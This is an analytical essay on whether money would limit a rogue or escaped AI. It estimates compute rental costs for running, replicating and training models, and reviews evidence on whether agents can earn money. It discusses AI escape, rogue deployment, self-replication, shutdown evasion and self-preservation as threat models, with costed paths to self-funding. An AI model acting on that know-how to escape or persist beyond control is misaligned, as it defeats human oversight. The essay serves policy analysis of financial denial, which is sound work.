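# Would money be the binding constraint on a rogue AI?

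## What does it mean for money to be the binding constraint?

A rogue AI is one that pursues its own aims outside the control of the people responsible for it. It would still need hardware that somebody owns and electricity that somebody pays for, and many of the things it might attempt would require people to do physical work or access to a building. Whichever of these it ran short of first would limit what it could do.

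Money is an obvious candidate for the binding constraint, partly because governments already have the tools to restrict access to it. They have long used financial denial against hostile groups, keeping them from getting, holding, moving or spending money. Financial denial would hold back a rogue AI only if a shortage of money stopped the AI from doing something.

Most current AI systems are built around a trained model, which is essentially a file of learned numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. Some developers keep their weights secret, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run. Running a trained model to get output is called inference. Training and inference both need compute, which means processors, memory and running time. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, but each copy occupies hardware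 for as long as it runs.

People usually expect a rogue AI to seek resources because resources help with almost any aim. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Agents with quite different final goals may pursue the same intermediate goals, because some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final ones. Nick Bostrom, whose formulation most of the literature uses, listed five, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) reproduces: self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources. The case for self-preservation is the strongest, because a system will fall short of a goal that takes time to reach if someone shuts it down too early.

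How much a system would seek is harder to say. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalized the idea using decision theory and found some truth in it. He concluded that it may have little predictive value, however, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by the power they bring without knowing its final goals. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that most people pursue money some of the time, but that showing an AI would pursue power on a catastrophic scale takes a much stronger argument. The weaker claim that a system would seek some resources is enough for a question about limits, since even a system with modest aims needs computers to run on.

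### Inputs in fixed proportions

A binding constraint is the limit that, if loosened slightly, would let the system achieve more, while loosening the others would change nothing. The idea is easiest to see where inputs have to go together in fixed proportions. A workshop with ten bicycle frames and six wheels can build three bicycles, and an eleventh frame would not help. For a rogue AI the same relation might read:

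output = min(compute/a, labour/b, access/c)

Here a, b and c are the amounts of computing power, human labour and physical access that one unit of output requires, and "min" means the smallest of the three ratios. A system with enough computing power for ten units, enough labour for four and enough access for seven produces four.

Economists measure how tight a constraint is by its shadow price, which Oxford Policy Management's *Why do we need diagnostics?* describes as the change in an actor's objective that follows from a change in the constrained input. In the case just given, one more hour of labour adds 1/b units of output, so that is labour's shadow price. More compute or more access adds nothing, so their shadow prices are zero. If labour increases until there is enough for eight units, but there is only enough access for seven, access becomes the limit and the shadow price of labour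 drops to zero.

Money does not appear in the formula, because no model runs on dollars. Money is a claim on the inputs that do appear. Suppose compute, labour and access are all for sale at steady prices, and that one unit of output costs k dollars once the system has bought the right amount of each. An income of M dollars then pays for M/k units. But sellers may supply only so much, or may refuse this buyer altogether, so the full relation is:

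output = min(M/k, compute available/a, labour available/b, access available/c)

Money is the binding constraint when M/k is the smallest term. One more dollar then adds 1/k units; otherwise it adds nothing. So money binds only if the system is buying its inputs rather than taking them or already having them, sellers are willing to sell to it, and one more dollar buys more of whatever is short. The last condition is a case of convertibility, the ease with which one resource can be turned into another.

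In a hypothetical example, one working unit of a rogue AI needs two servers, each rented around the clock at $20 an hour, and ten hours of human help a week at $30 an hour. It needs no physical access. The servers cost $6,720 a week and the help $300, for a total of $7,020. An income of $70,200 a week therefore pays for ten units.

Now suppose that only four servers are available. Two units run, at a cost of $14,040, and the remaining $56,160 buys nothing. The shadow price of money is zero. A defender who halves the system's income achieves nothing that week, because funds must fall by more than 80% before anything stops. Removing one server immediately stops half a unit, if a unit can run for part of the week.

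An input's share of total spending is a poor guide to whether it is the binding constraint. In this example, human help makes up about 4% of spending, but if only fifteen hours of it were available, output would stop at 1.5 units even with plenty of servers.

A shortage of willing sellers can make extra money useless or only reduce what it buys, depending on whether anyone will sell more at a higher price. Suppose the four servers at $20 an hour are still the only ones at that price, but a less scrupulous supplier offers as many more as the system can pay for at $100 an hour. Each further unit now costs $33,900 a week. The idle $56,160 pays for about 1.7 of them, and total output rises from two units to roughly 3.7. Money is again the binding constraint, so any cut in income reduces output, although each dollar buys much less than it did at the ordinary price.

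Fixed proportions are a simplification, because a real system might make do with less human help by running for longer, or with fewer servers by switching to a smaller model. When it can make such swaps, a shortage of one input makes the work harder without stopping it, and several resources can have shadow prices above zero at the same time. The sensible question is then which shortage limits the system most, and answering it requires comparing unlike things, such as a thousand dollars and an hour on a server.

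### Four cases and four aims

Where the AI runs, and who is helping it, changes which term in the formula is smallest.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the first case, an AI still inside its developer's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked whether agents there could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected that robustness to increase substantially in the coming months. The report is weaker than a full audit, because the companies could redact their own information and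 could withdraw silently before approving any disclosure. The obstacles METR weighed were security and monitoring. These agents run on processors the developer has already paid for, so it is hard to see how an extra thousand dollars would help them.

METR's 2024 analysis of "rogue replication" described agents that operate without human control, acquire resources, evade shutdown and multiply. An escaped AI that pays for its compute is the case where money is most likely to be the binding constraint, though it may not be if sellers refuse to deal with the AI. If an escaped AI runs on stolen compute, someone else pays, and the AI is limited by how much hardware it can take over and how long it can stay there before the owner notices. It might still need some money, for instance to pay a person for a task that software cannot do.

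The remaining case is an AI with willing human backers, who assist the system without directing it. A stolen model that simply obeys the thief is a case of human misuse. Backers can provide money, but also a name, a bank account, a rented room and their own labour, and these may be more useful to the system than the money. Someone trying to cut off its funds would have to look at the backers' finances as well as the system's own.

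Whether money binds depends as much on the system's aim as on its setting. A system that seeks only to keep running has limited needs. In the invented example, if one unit is enough, any income above $7,020 a week is a reserve, and a defender would have to remove more than 90% of a $70,200 weekly income to threaten the system. A system that seeks to grow has no such limit, so some constraint always binds. Which constraint binds can change as the system grows. For example, it could be short of money at ten copies and short of sellers or electricity at ten thousand.

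Carrying out one harmful act involves a different kind of threshold. The system needs a particular set of things once, perhaps including a material or a person inside a facility, and their total cost may be small. A lack of money could prevent the act, but once the system can cover that cost, more money doesn't help.

Holding lasting power requires much that money cannot straightforwardly buy. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat a system's effective power as depending on its cognitive capabilities, autonomy, access to resources, delegated authority and coordination with other systems and institutions, all within the surrounding environment and its controls. Money is only one kind of resource, and they add that resources count only if the system can use them in practice. For example, a large balance in an account the system cannot draw on does not add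 to its power.

### How economists find the constraint that binds

The formula is simple because it assumes the quantities are known. Usually they aren't, and economists who advise poor countries have had to infer from indirect signs which of many shortages is holding back growth. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) proposed a method for this. It argued that governments received long lists of reforms, had the political strength to carry out only a few, and often chose ones that made little difference.

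In Hausmann and colleagues' model, every distortion in an economy, such as a tax or a missing market, has a multiplier, λ, which is the direct gain in welfare from reducing that distortion slightly. The multiplier is zero when the constraint does not bind. The full gain also includes knock-on effects, since easing one distortion can worsen or relieve others. They regard these effects as nearly impossible to work out in advance, so they advise reducing the distortion with the largest λ. They warn against choosing the largest distortion instead. For example, removing a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing may do almost nothing if businesses see little worth investing in.

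Their comparison of Brazil and El Salvador applies the method to money. Both countries saved little and grew slowly in the years around 2000. Funds were plainly scarce in Brazil. Foreign debt stood at 460% of exports in 1998, investors demanded more than 12 percentage points of extra interest on the country's foreign bonds, and the overnight interest rate after inflation exceeded 30%. Brazil grew when foreign lenders relaxed, and its growth fell when they pulled back. El Salvador, by contrast, had an investment-grade credit rating and the lowest lending rates among 16 Latin American countries, and its banks had so much spare cash that they lent it to firms in neighbouring states. The money emigrants sent home was also rising sharply, but domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and total investment barely moved, because El Salvador was short of productive things to invest in.

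*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) systematised the approach, and *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) set out the resulting four signals of a binding constraint. If a resource binds, its price should be high, loosening the constraint should change the outcome, people should be working to get round it, and those who need little of the resource should do better than those who need a lot. Economists in this field call the last signal the test of "camels and hippos", because in a desert one expects to find camels, which need little water, and not hippos, which need a great deal.

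Having little of something is not the same as any of these signals. Workers in Chiapas, the poorest state in Mexico, had on average 2.2 fewer years of schooling than the typical Mexican worker in 2010. Santos and Hani report that workers in Chiapas also earned 35.8% less than workers elsewhere in Mexico with the same schooling, experience, gender and ethnic origin, which is not what one would expect if employers in Chiapas were bidding against each other for scarce skills.

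Prices can mislead in the other direction too. When lenders ration credit or a government caps interest rates, the observed price no longer reflects how scarce credit is. This matters for a rogue AI because a seller that refuses a customer does not raise its list price. Servers in the invented example would still be listed at $20 an hour, although a fifth one was worth far more than that to the system. An observer looking only at the price list would conclude that compute was cheap and that money must be the problem.

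Rodrik (2013) points out in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics* that any explanation predicts particular evidence. If money is the binding constraint on rogue AIs, extra funds should lead to extra running copies fairly quickly. Systems that need little money, because they run on a developer's hardware or on stolen machines, should do better than those that must cover their own costs. If the binding constraint is that sellers refuse to sell to them, funds should pile up unspent, or go on intermediaries and inflated prices.

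Attempts to get around a constraint are the hardest of these signs to interpret. An AI might steal compute because it can't afford to rent it, because it has plenty of money but can't find a seller, or because stealing is cheaper than renting. The theft looks the same in all three cases, but more money would have changed the AI's behavior only in the first.

The binding constraint can also change over time. The Dominican Republic grew fast for more than a decade on fairly modest reforms, until a banking crisis interrupted its growth in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues interpret this as a country getting around one constraint and growing until another, its weak institutions, became binding. Similarly, a rogue AI that started with little money and then found a steady income could grow until something other than money held it back, so a finding that money is the binding constraint at one scale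 would have to be checked again at the next.

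## What would it cost a rogue AI to keep running and to grow?

An escaped AI that pays for its compute has one large regular expense, the rent on processors, and anyone who knows the size of the model can estimate it. A model's weights consist of numbers called parameters, each of which takes up a certain number of bytes. Multiplying the two gives the memory the model needs. Dividing that by the memory of one processor gives the number of processors, and the hourly rent gives the cost of a year, which has 8,760 hours:

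memory = parameters × bytes per parameter

processors = memory / memory per processor, rounded up

yearly cost = processors × hourly rent × 8,760

Developers commonly use two bytes per parameter, but an operator can round the parameters to one byte or even half a byte, so that the model needs less memory but loses some accuracy. Rohlf pointed out in *AI Replication* (2024) that an agent running low on resources could make them last longer this way.

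### The bill for three sizes of model

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters. Storing them at one byte each takes 744 GB of memory. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre processor, has 141 GB, so six would hold the parameters. Sellers usually rent them in servers of eight, which have 1,128 GB in total and leave 384 GB free for running the model. If each processor costs $3 an hour, the server costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year.

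How much the weights are rounded affects how many servers the system has to rent. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives the size of GLM-5.2 as over 1 TB, which is more than one byte per parameter. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would take up 1,488 GB, and the system would have to rent a second server.

For the hourly rent of an H200 in late 2026, $3 is a reasonable lower limit and $6.88 a reasonable upper limit. *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, from the price service Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), describes a buyer in South China willing to pay up to 134,000 yuan a month for a server, or about $3.30 per processor-hour at seven yuan to the dollar. A supplier called the budget workable, but SMM did not record a completed deal. The cloud company Nebius has charged $5.40 since October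 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The highest figure, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), is $6.88 on November 28, after a 14.7% rise in one week. At that price, the server in SMM's report would cost about $480,000 a year.

Part of the spread comes from how people measure prices. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the older H100 at $2.74 an hour in completed rentals and $3.53 in the middle of a list of advertised prices. The completed-rental figure gives more weight to high-volume rentals. A newcomer renting one server at short notice would probably pay closer to the advertised price.

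The system could also switch chips. An H100 has only 80 GB of memory, so GLM-5.2 would need ten of them, which means renting two full servers. At the late November price of $2.95 an hour per H100, two servers would cost about $413,000 a year, less than one H200 server at $6.88 an hour per chip. Splitting a model across two servers can slow it down, but having the option limits how much a high price for one chip can raise the system's costs.

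Buying makes less sense than renting for a system that may have to move. SMM reports a single asking price of 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server, while SMM's *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again* gives a top monthly rent of 85,000 yuan. The purchase price equals 40 months of rent at that rate, before electricity, and the owner would also need somewhere to put the machine.

Small models are far cheaper to run. A model with 9 billion parameters takes up 9 GB at one byte per parameter, and one with 30 billion takes up 15 GB at half a byte. Either fits on an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory. SMM found a Chinese platform renting these cards for 1.92 yuan an hour, or roughly $2,400 a year.

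Even cheaper hardware can run such a model, but very slowly. Tom's Hardware describes an experiment in which Anthropic ran a Google model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each, or $825 in total. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. Anthropic estimated that at this speed the model would need 71 to 150 hours just to set up the software for running a model on a new machine. Hardware with enough memory can therefore run a model, but may be too slow for the model to do anything useful.

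Developers do not usually publish the size of their most capable models. Some people believe the largest have more than 5 trillion parameters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). At one byte each, 5 trillion parameters take up 5,000 GB of memory, which is more than four H200 servers hold. Five servers cost $1.05 million a year at $3 per GPU per hour, and $2.4 million at $6.88.

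Newer chips would bring the upper figure down. Nvidia's B300 has about twice the memory of an H200, so three servers would be enough. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports a late-November price of $7.19 an hour per chip, or $1.5 million a year for the three servers. EconoTimes reports $10.85 a few days later, or $2.3 million a year. Price indexes differ so much that these totals are reliable to one significant figure at most. The order of magnitude is still clear: a few thousand dollars for a small model, a few hundred thousand for a large open-weight one, and one or two million for a frontier model whose weights had left the developer.

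### Many agents on one server

A server that holds GLM-5.2 can run many agents at once. To produce a token, its processors must read the model's weights from memory, and with a single agent this takes longer than the arithmetic. All the agents use the same weights, so one read can serve a whole group of them, a technique called batching.

Each agent still needs some memory of its own for the text it is working with, and longer texts take more. If each agent needs 8 GB, the 384 GB left over on the server has room for 48 agents. The cost per agent then falls from $24 an hour to 50 cents, or about $4,400 a year. At the higher rent it is $1.15 an hour, or about $10,000 a year. If the agents worked with much longer texts and needed 32 GB each, only 12 would fit and each would cost four times as much. Sharing also slows every agent down somewhat, so 48 agents do less than 48 times the work of one.

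Agents that browse websites or run programs also need ordinary computers. Nebius charges $0.015 an hour for a unit of CPU processing and $0.0045 an hour for each gigabyte of memory. If every agent had two such units and 8 GB, the extra cost for all 48 would be about $28,000 a year, a noticeable but small addition to the server rent of $210,000.

Because agents share a server, the cost of running them rises in steps. The first agent requires renting a whole server, and the next 47 add almost nothing to the rent. Slightly reducing the system's income might therefore have no effect, or might stop all 48 agents at once.

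A rogue AI that ran out of money could start running again later, provided that a copy of its weights survived and something or someone could restart it. Many sellers rent by the hour, so a system with half the money it needed for a year could run for half the year. Storing 744 GB of weights costs around $180 a year at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte per month.

### Ten thousand processors

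A rogue AI that grows by copying itself would pay about twice as much for twice as many servers. Ten thousand H200s make up 1,250 servers, which could run 60,000 agents under the same assumptions. These servers would cost $263 million a year at $3 per GPU-hour and about $600 million at $6.88.

At this scale a buyer negotiates a contract, and the price depends heavily on its length. In Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, the data-centre company IREN said it had signed contracts worth $22 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment on a five-year term, and more than $40 million on a shorter one. If a current processor and its share of the server draw about two kilowatts, ten thousand processors need 20 megawatts. Renting them would then cost $440 million a year on the five-year term and over $800 million on the shorter one. IREN's five-year customer also agreed to pay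 about 90% of the cost of the processors in advance. A rogue AI that could not make such a commitment would face the higher price, if a seller accepted it at all.

The cost per agent is more informative than the total. Each agent costs 50 cents to $1.15 an hour to run, so growth pays for itself as long as each additional agent earns more than that. A rogue AI could then rent one server and use the proceeds to rent the next, without first raising $263 million.

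### Training a successor

Each new copy of a model is only as capable as the first. A rogue AI could train a better model, but training one costs much more than running one. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward this total.

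Take a hypothetical frontier model that uses 500 billion parameters per token and learns from 100 trillion tokens. Training it requires

6 × 500 billion × 100 trillion = 3 × 10²⁶ operations

An H200 might manage 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, about 40% of its theoretical maximum. At that rate, the training run would take 208 million processor-hours, which would cost $625 million at $3 an hour or $1.4 billion at $6.88. It would take nearly two and a half years on ten thousand processors, or about three months on a hundred thousand.

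Both inputs are guesses, and halving both the parameters and the training text would cut the bill to a quarter. The estimate also covers only one successful run. Developers use more compute on experiments and failed attempts, and they pay for data and staff. Even at a quarter of the bill, the run would cost more than $150 million, enough to rent a single GLM-5.2 server for about 740 years at the same price.

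Rohlf reached a similar conclusion in 2024 without calculating the costs. He thought lawful online work would probably earn an agent enough to keep running and to copy itself, but not enough to train new models. He was sceptical of the whole scenario and treated it as a thought experiment. His distinction holds up well at late-2026 prices, because training new models costs so much more than running and copying an existing one that even a large error in either estimate would not change the conclusion.

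A rogue AI would have cheaper ways to improve. Rohlf noted that an agent could fine-tune its own model, or train it a little further for a narrow purpose, with a small fraction of the compute. It could also wait for a developer to pay for training a better open-weight model, then download that. But a model trained by someone else might not share the system's aims, so a system that wanted to preserve its goals would have a reason to prefer fine-tuning, or to use the downloaded model only as a tool.

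### Which costs are falling

The rent on processors mostly rose in 2026. H200 rents went up 160% from the start of the year and H100 rents 35%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Analysts had expected both to fall once Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reports that Indian start-ups faced increases of 20 to 70% over a year.

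The increase was steepest for the newest hardware. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks advertised prices at 75 providers. The median for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the previous generation, which includes the H100 and H200, rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. The oldest group became cheaper. These changes partly reflect which chips were listed each month, but they suggest that a system using older hardware would have avoided most of the increase.

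Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026), a Greek report that draws on the news site Axios, describes H100 rents rising during the year while two indexes of token prices fell. It attributes the fall to cheaper open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Cheaper open-weight models would help a rogue AI directly because it could run them itself, but it would benefit from the price war only if it bought tokens from those companies, which would put it under their supervision.

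How far the cost of running a rogue AI could fall depends on how quickly small models catch up. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in Anthropic's tests to complete a self-copying task, and smaller ones managed only parts of it. Anthropic projects that a model with about 30 billion parameters could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. If so, a capability that now costs at least $210,000 a year in server rent would run on a $2,400 graphics card. The projection extends a past trend in general capability scores, but a small model might reach the same score and still fail at long tasks. Even if the projection is several years too early, financial denial gets harder each year because defenders have to keep the system from getting smaller and smaller sums.

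Keeping up with the leading laboratories would cost a rogue AI more than continuing to run. Doubling both a model's parameters and the text it learns from quadruples the number of operations needed for training, and those operations have to run on the hardware whose rent has risen most. According to an index cited by The Business Times, renting a B300 chip cost $4.55 an hour in late 2025 and $7.19 a year later.

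Rents may now be starting to fall. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply at the end of November. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese summary of that report, cites one executive who saw rents on multi-year contracts for some of the most advanced chips fall by 30 to 40% within weeks. A 40% fall from $6.88 would bring the GLM-5.2 server down to about $290,000 a year, still within the range given above. The same fall would save a system training a successor several hundred million dollars, but almost any system that could afford only the server would still be unable to afford the training.

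### What each aim would cost

A single harmful act may need very little compute. A server running GLM-5.2 costs $18,000 to $40,000 a month. In a month, 48 agents on that server can work about 35,000 hours, about as many as 17 people would work full time in a year. That might be enough to plan a fraud or deceive one official, if the model is capable of it.

Lasting power is the aim whose cost is hardest to estimate. An AI that had to match the leading laboratories would need a large cluster all year, because those laboratories start on the next model as soon as they finish one. Renting a hundred thousand processors costs $2.6 billion a year at the lower rate. But an AI that gained influence through people already in power might need only a few servers.

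The table uses rents of $3 and $6.88 per processor-hour, except for the small model, and leaves out human help and physical inputs.

| Aim | Compute | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a small model running | One gaming graphics card | About $2,400 a year |
| Keep GLM-5.2 running | 8 processors | $210,000 to $480,000 a year |
| Keep a frontier model running | 40 processors | $1.05 million to $2.4 million a year |
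| Carry out one harmful act that needs little compute | 8 processors for a month | $18,000 to $40,000, once |
| Grow to 60,000 agents | 10,000 processors | $263 million to $600 million a year |
| Train a frontier successor | 100,000 processors for three months | $625 million to $1.4 billion, once |
| Hold lasting power by matching the leading laboratories | 100,000 processors all year | $2.6 billion to $6 billion a year |

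## Could it earn or steal enough money?

An agent that shares a rented GLM-5.2 server with 47 others costs between 50 cents and $1.15 an hour to run. People charge far more than that for most work done on a computer. An escaped AI could therefore cover that cost with a modest amount of work, if the work was good enough to sell and other agents had not already pushed the price down.

### How much paid work can agents do?

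*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields including architecture, game development and data analysis. Professionals had spent more than 6,000 hours on the projects, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, and they were worth $144,000 in total, according to the technology news site The Decoder. An agent attempts each project from start to finish, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

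The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Part of the rise may come from the software around the models, which the Center upgraded at the same time. Several stronger models have appeared since.

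The average project paid $600 and took a human 25 hours. If clients paid only for acceptable work, an agent with a 15.8% success rate would earn roughly $95 per attempt. Suppose its model has 5 trillion parameters and runs on five H200 servers. The servers would have 640 GB of memory to spare, enough for 80 agents at 8 GB each, and each agent would cost $1.50 to $3.44 an hour in rent. If an attempt also took 25 hours, it would cost $38 to $86. The agent would make a profit, though a small one at the higher rent, and it would make more if it worked faster than a person. At the 2.5% success rate of the first agents, it would earn $15 per attempt and lose money. Under these assumptions, the break-even success rate is between 6% and 14%, depending on the rent. The best agents passed that range in 2026.

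The estimate is generous. Agents probably succeed more often at easier, cheaper projects, so the ones they complete would pay less than $600. More importantly, agents in the test are given the work, while a freelancer has to find clients, agree on a price, deal with changes and get paid. A freelancer who delivered unusable work five times out of six would soon have trouble finding clients. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the tasks in this index and two similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could do whole jobs.

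Running a business requires more of this surrounding work. Andon Labs, which tests how AI agents run businesses, built a simulated vending machine. Each task was simple, but *Vending-Bench* (2025) found that agents often got worse over long runs. Andon Labs later extended the simulation to a full year and added an "Arena" in which several agents compete, each with its own machine. *AutoVend* (2026), which tests agents on a larger vending operation, notes that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails. An agent with a good product and careless bookkeeping could finish with the same balance as one with a poor product and careful bookkeeping.

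Anthropic and Andon Labs also tried this with real goods in Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. The first version lost money, partly because it sold some items for less than they had cost. Anthropic later judged that an AI running a business no longer seemed so far-fetched, but that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" remained wide. That gap matters a good deal for an escaped AI, because nobody would cover its losses.

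### Agents that have to pay their own way

Some people have tested this by giving agents a fixed sum and letting them run until it was gone. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents $600 each and no assigned task. The agents ran on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and had memory, internet access and means of payment. None earned enough to keep going, and from May 9 the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85 a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that one agent had compiled, the first money any of them had earned on its own.

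An allowance of $15 a day is about $5,500 a year, within the $4,400 to $10,000 a year that running one agent on a shared GLM-5.2 server would cost. So the income these agents failed to reach was roughly what an escaped AI would need for each of its copies.

Masumori and colleagues say the agents failed because they weren't yet good at sustained work of their own choosing and had almost no way to earn money online. Websites required phone numbers or proof that the visitor was human, and several ways of making money became unavailable to them. The researchers also noticed that models that are good at solving problems they are given are much worse at finding problems whose solution would help them survive. If that is right, tests such as the Remote Labor Index overstate what an agent would earn when left to itself.

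However, OpenLife is weak evidence about an AI determined to make money. One of its agents composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and another made animations from text characters. On the other hand, the researchers opened accounts for the agents and repaired failures, which nobody would do for an escaped AI without human backers.

In 2026, Conway Research released Automaton, an open-source agent whose explicit goal is to survive. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* explains that the agent checks its cryptocurrency wallet at regular intervals, spends less when the balance is low, and stops running when the balance reaches zero. Conway also sells servers and inference for payment in stablecoins, which are digital tokens that track the value of an ordinary currency. Bankless added that nobody had yet verified whether this worked at any meaningful scale.

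TBPN Digest (2026) reports that the founder, Sigil Wen, has claimed that thousands of these agents were running. This is the operator's own count, and no audited results seem to exist. Even a correct count would be weak evidence of earnings, because an agent can run for months on money its owner deposited. Having a wallet does not bring in customers either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a wallet lets an agent make payments without a person approving each one, but does not make the agent more intelligent.

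Another service, build or die, rents out agents with their own computer and wallet. Its operator wrote in Product Hunt's *build or die* that 13 of the first 23 agents had stopped running. One of them had spent $11 a day on a Claude model and lasted less than a week, while an agent that was still running had built 35 browser games to try to earn revenue. The operator's later list of stopped agents, build or die's *The Graveyard*, had 66 entries. Users had switched off some of these agents, so the list doesn't show how many went bankrupt. The agents still running may have been funded by their users' deposits.

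Some agents do find buyers. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*, Bronsdon (2026) describes commissioning an agent after seeing a post about one that was emailing people looking for freelance work to pay for its tokens. He was curious, and it struck him as science fiction. Such curiosity may support a handful of agents, but it is unlikely to support thousands.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, cite a better result: an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is $1.19 an hour, slightly more than the upper estimate for one agent on a shared server, but it is one person's report of a single week. Qu and colleagues state the condition for an agent to fund itself as follows:

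expected revenue ≥ inference + outside tools + servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

The last term is easy to forget, but an agent that gets stuck and tries again pays for every attempt, whether or not anyone buys the result. Qu and colleagues think self-funding agents could appear soon, but they acknowledge there is still little evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods.

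### Did the crypto-trading agents earn anything?

An AI that made money by trading would not need to find clients. Since late 2024, many projects have advertised AI agents that invest in cryptocurrency, and the tokens these projects sold reached a combined value of more than $3 billion. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) started with more than 1,900 projects that called themselves AI and chose 10 investment agents to study more closely.

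Only three of the 10 agents actively traded with pooled funds. Four had public wallet addresses, but even for those, Yu and colleagues could not establish whether the software or a person had started each transaction. They do not claim that the sample represents the whole market, so their findings do not show that most of the 1,900 projects faked their autonomy. Developers of ElizaOS, one of the two main systems for building such agents, told the researchers that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. Developers of the other, Virtuals Protocol, said the successful agents had depended on people with trading experience.

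Most of the money came from people who bought the tokens. The treasury of the largest project, ai16z, was worth almost $23 million at its peak, enough to rent a GLM-5.2 server for about a century at $3 per processor-hour. By the end of November 2025 it held $139,000, enough for eight months. Across 11 projects, the treasuries were still up $34 million on paper in early 2026, while the 925,000 token holders had lost a total of $192 million. The tokens had fallen by an average of 93% from their highest prices.

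These cases show that a fashionable story can raise far more money than trading skill, but identifiable teams or organisations ran the agents. To raise money this way, a rogue AI would need backers, or would have to persuade investors without revealing that nobody was in charge. It would also have to sell before the fashion passed, which took only a few months in this market.

### Why competition would reduce its income

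Even an agent that does good work may not earn much from it. Suppose an hour of its work sells for $5 and costs 50 cents to produce. Anyone who can rent a server can download the same open-weight model and offer the work for $4. New sellers keep undercutting each other as long as they can cover their costs, so the price settles just above 50 cents, with the difference covering overheads. Customers then get the benefit of cheap AI work, and a rogue AI that rents servers at the market rate earns almost nothing beyond its costs.

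This argument holds only if rivals can rent compute at a similar price, they have models about as good, customers don't mind which seller they use, and new sellers can enter quickly. GLM-5.2 and models like it largely meet the first two conditions.

Rising costs can also eliminate profit. If each server earns far more than its rent, people try to rent more servers. When chips are scarce, owners can raise the rent until it absorbs most of the gain. In 2026 processor rents rose while two indexes of token prices fell, which put pressure on the profit margins of sellers of AI output.

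A rogue AI might do worse than its honest rivals. It could have to pay a middleman or higher rent, and it couldn't sue a customer who refused to pay. If rivals spent 50 cents on an hour of work and sold it for 55 cents, an AI whose costs were 20% higher would lose 5 cents on every hour it sold. But it would pay no taxes, salaries or dividends. It is hard to say whether these savings would outweigh the disadvantages, and the answer probably depends on how difficult sellers of compute make it to become a customer.

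Even if competition pushed an AI's income down to the rent on its servers, it could keep running indefinitely, but all its agents would have to work for customers all the time. The share of working hours needed to cover rent is p/r, where p is the hourly cost of a server and r is its hourly revenue. If a server costs $20 an hour and earns $30, two-thirds of the hours go to rent and one-third is free for the AI's own aims. If it earns only $20, no hours are free.

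### Where profits could last longer

A stolen copy of a leading model would have an advantage over anything built on open weights. The developer's prices have to recover the cost of research and training, but the stolen copy would only have to cover its running costs, so it could charge less. It might also do work that the developer refuses to sell. But this advantage would fade as better models were released. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months, so an AI that escaped with the leading score at the start of that period would have completed about one-sixth as many projects as the leader at the end. Training a successor costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and an AI that could not raise this would fall further behind with each new release.

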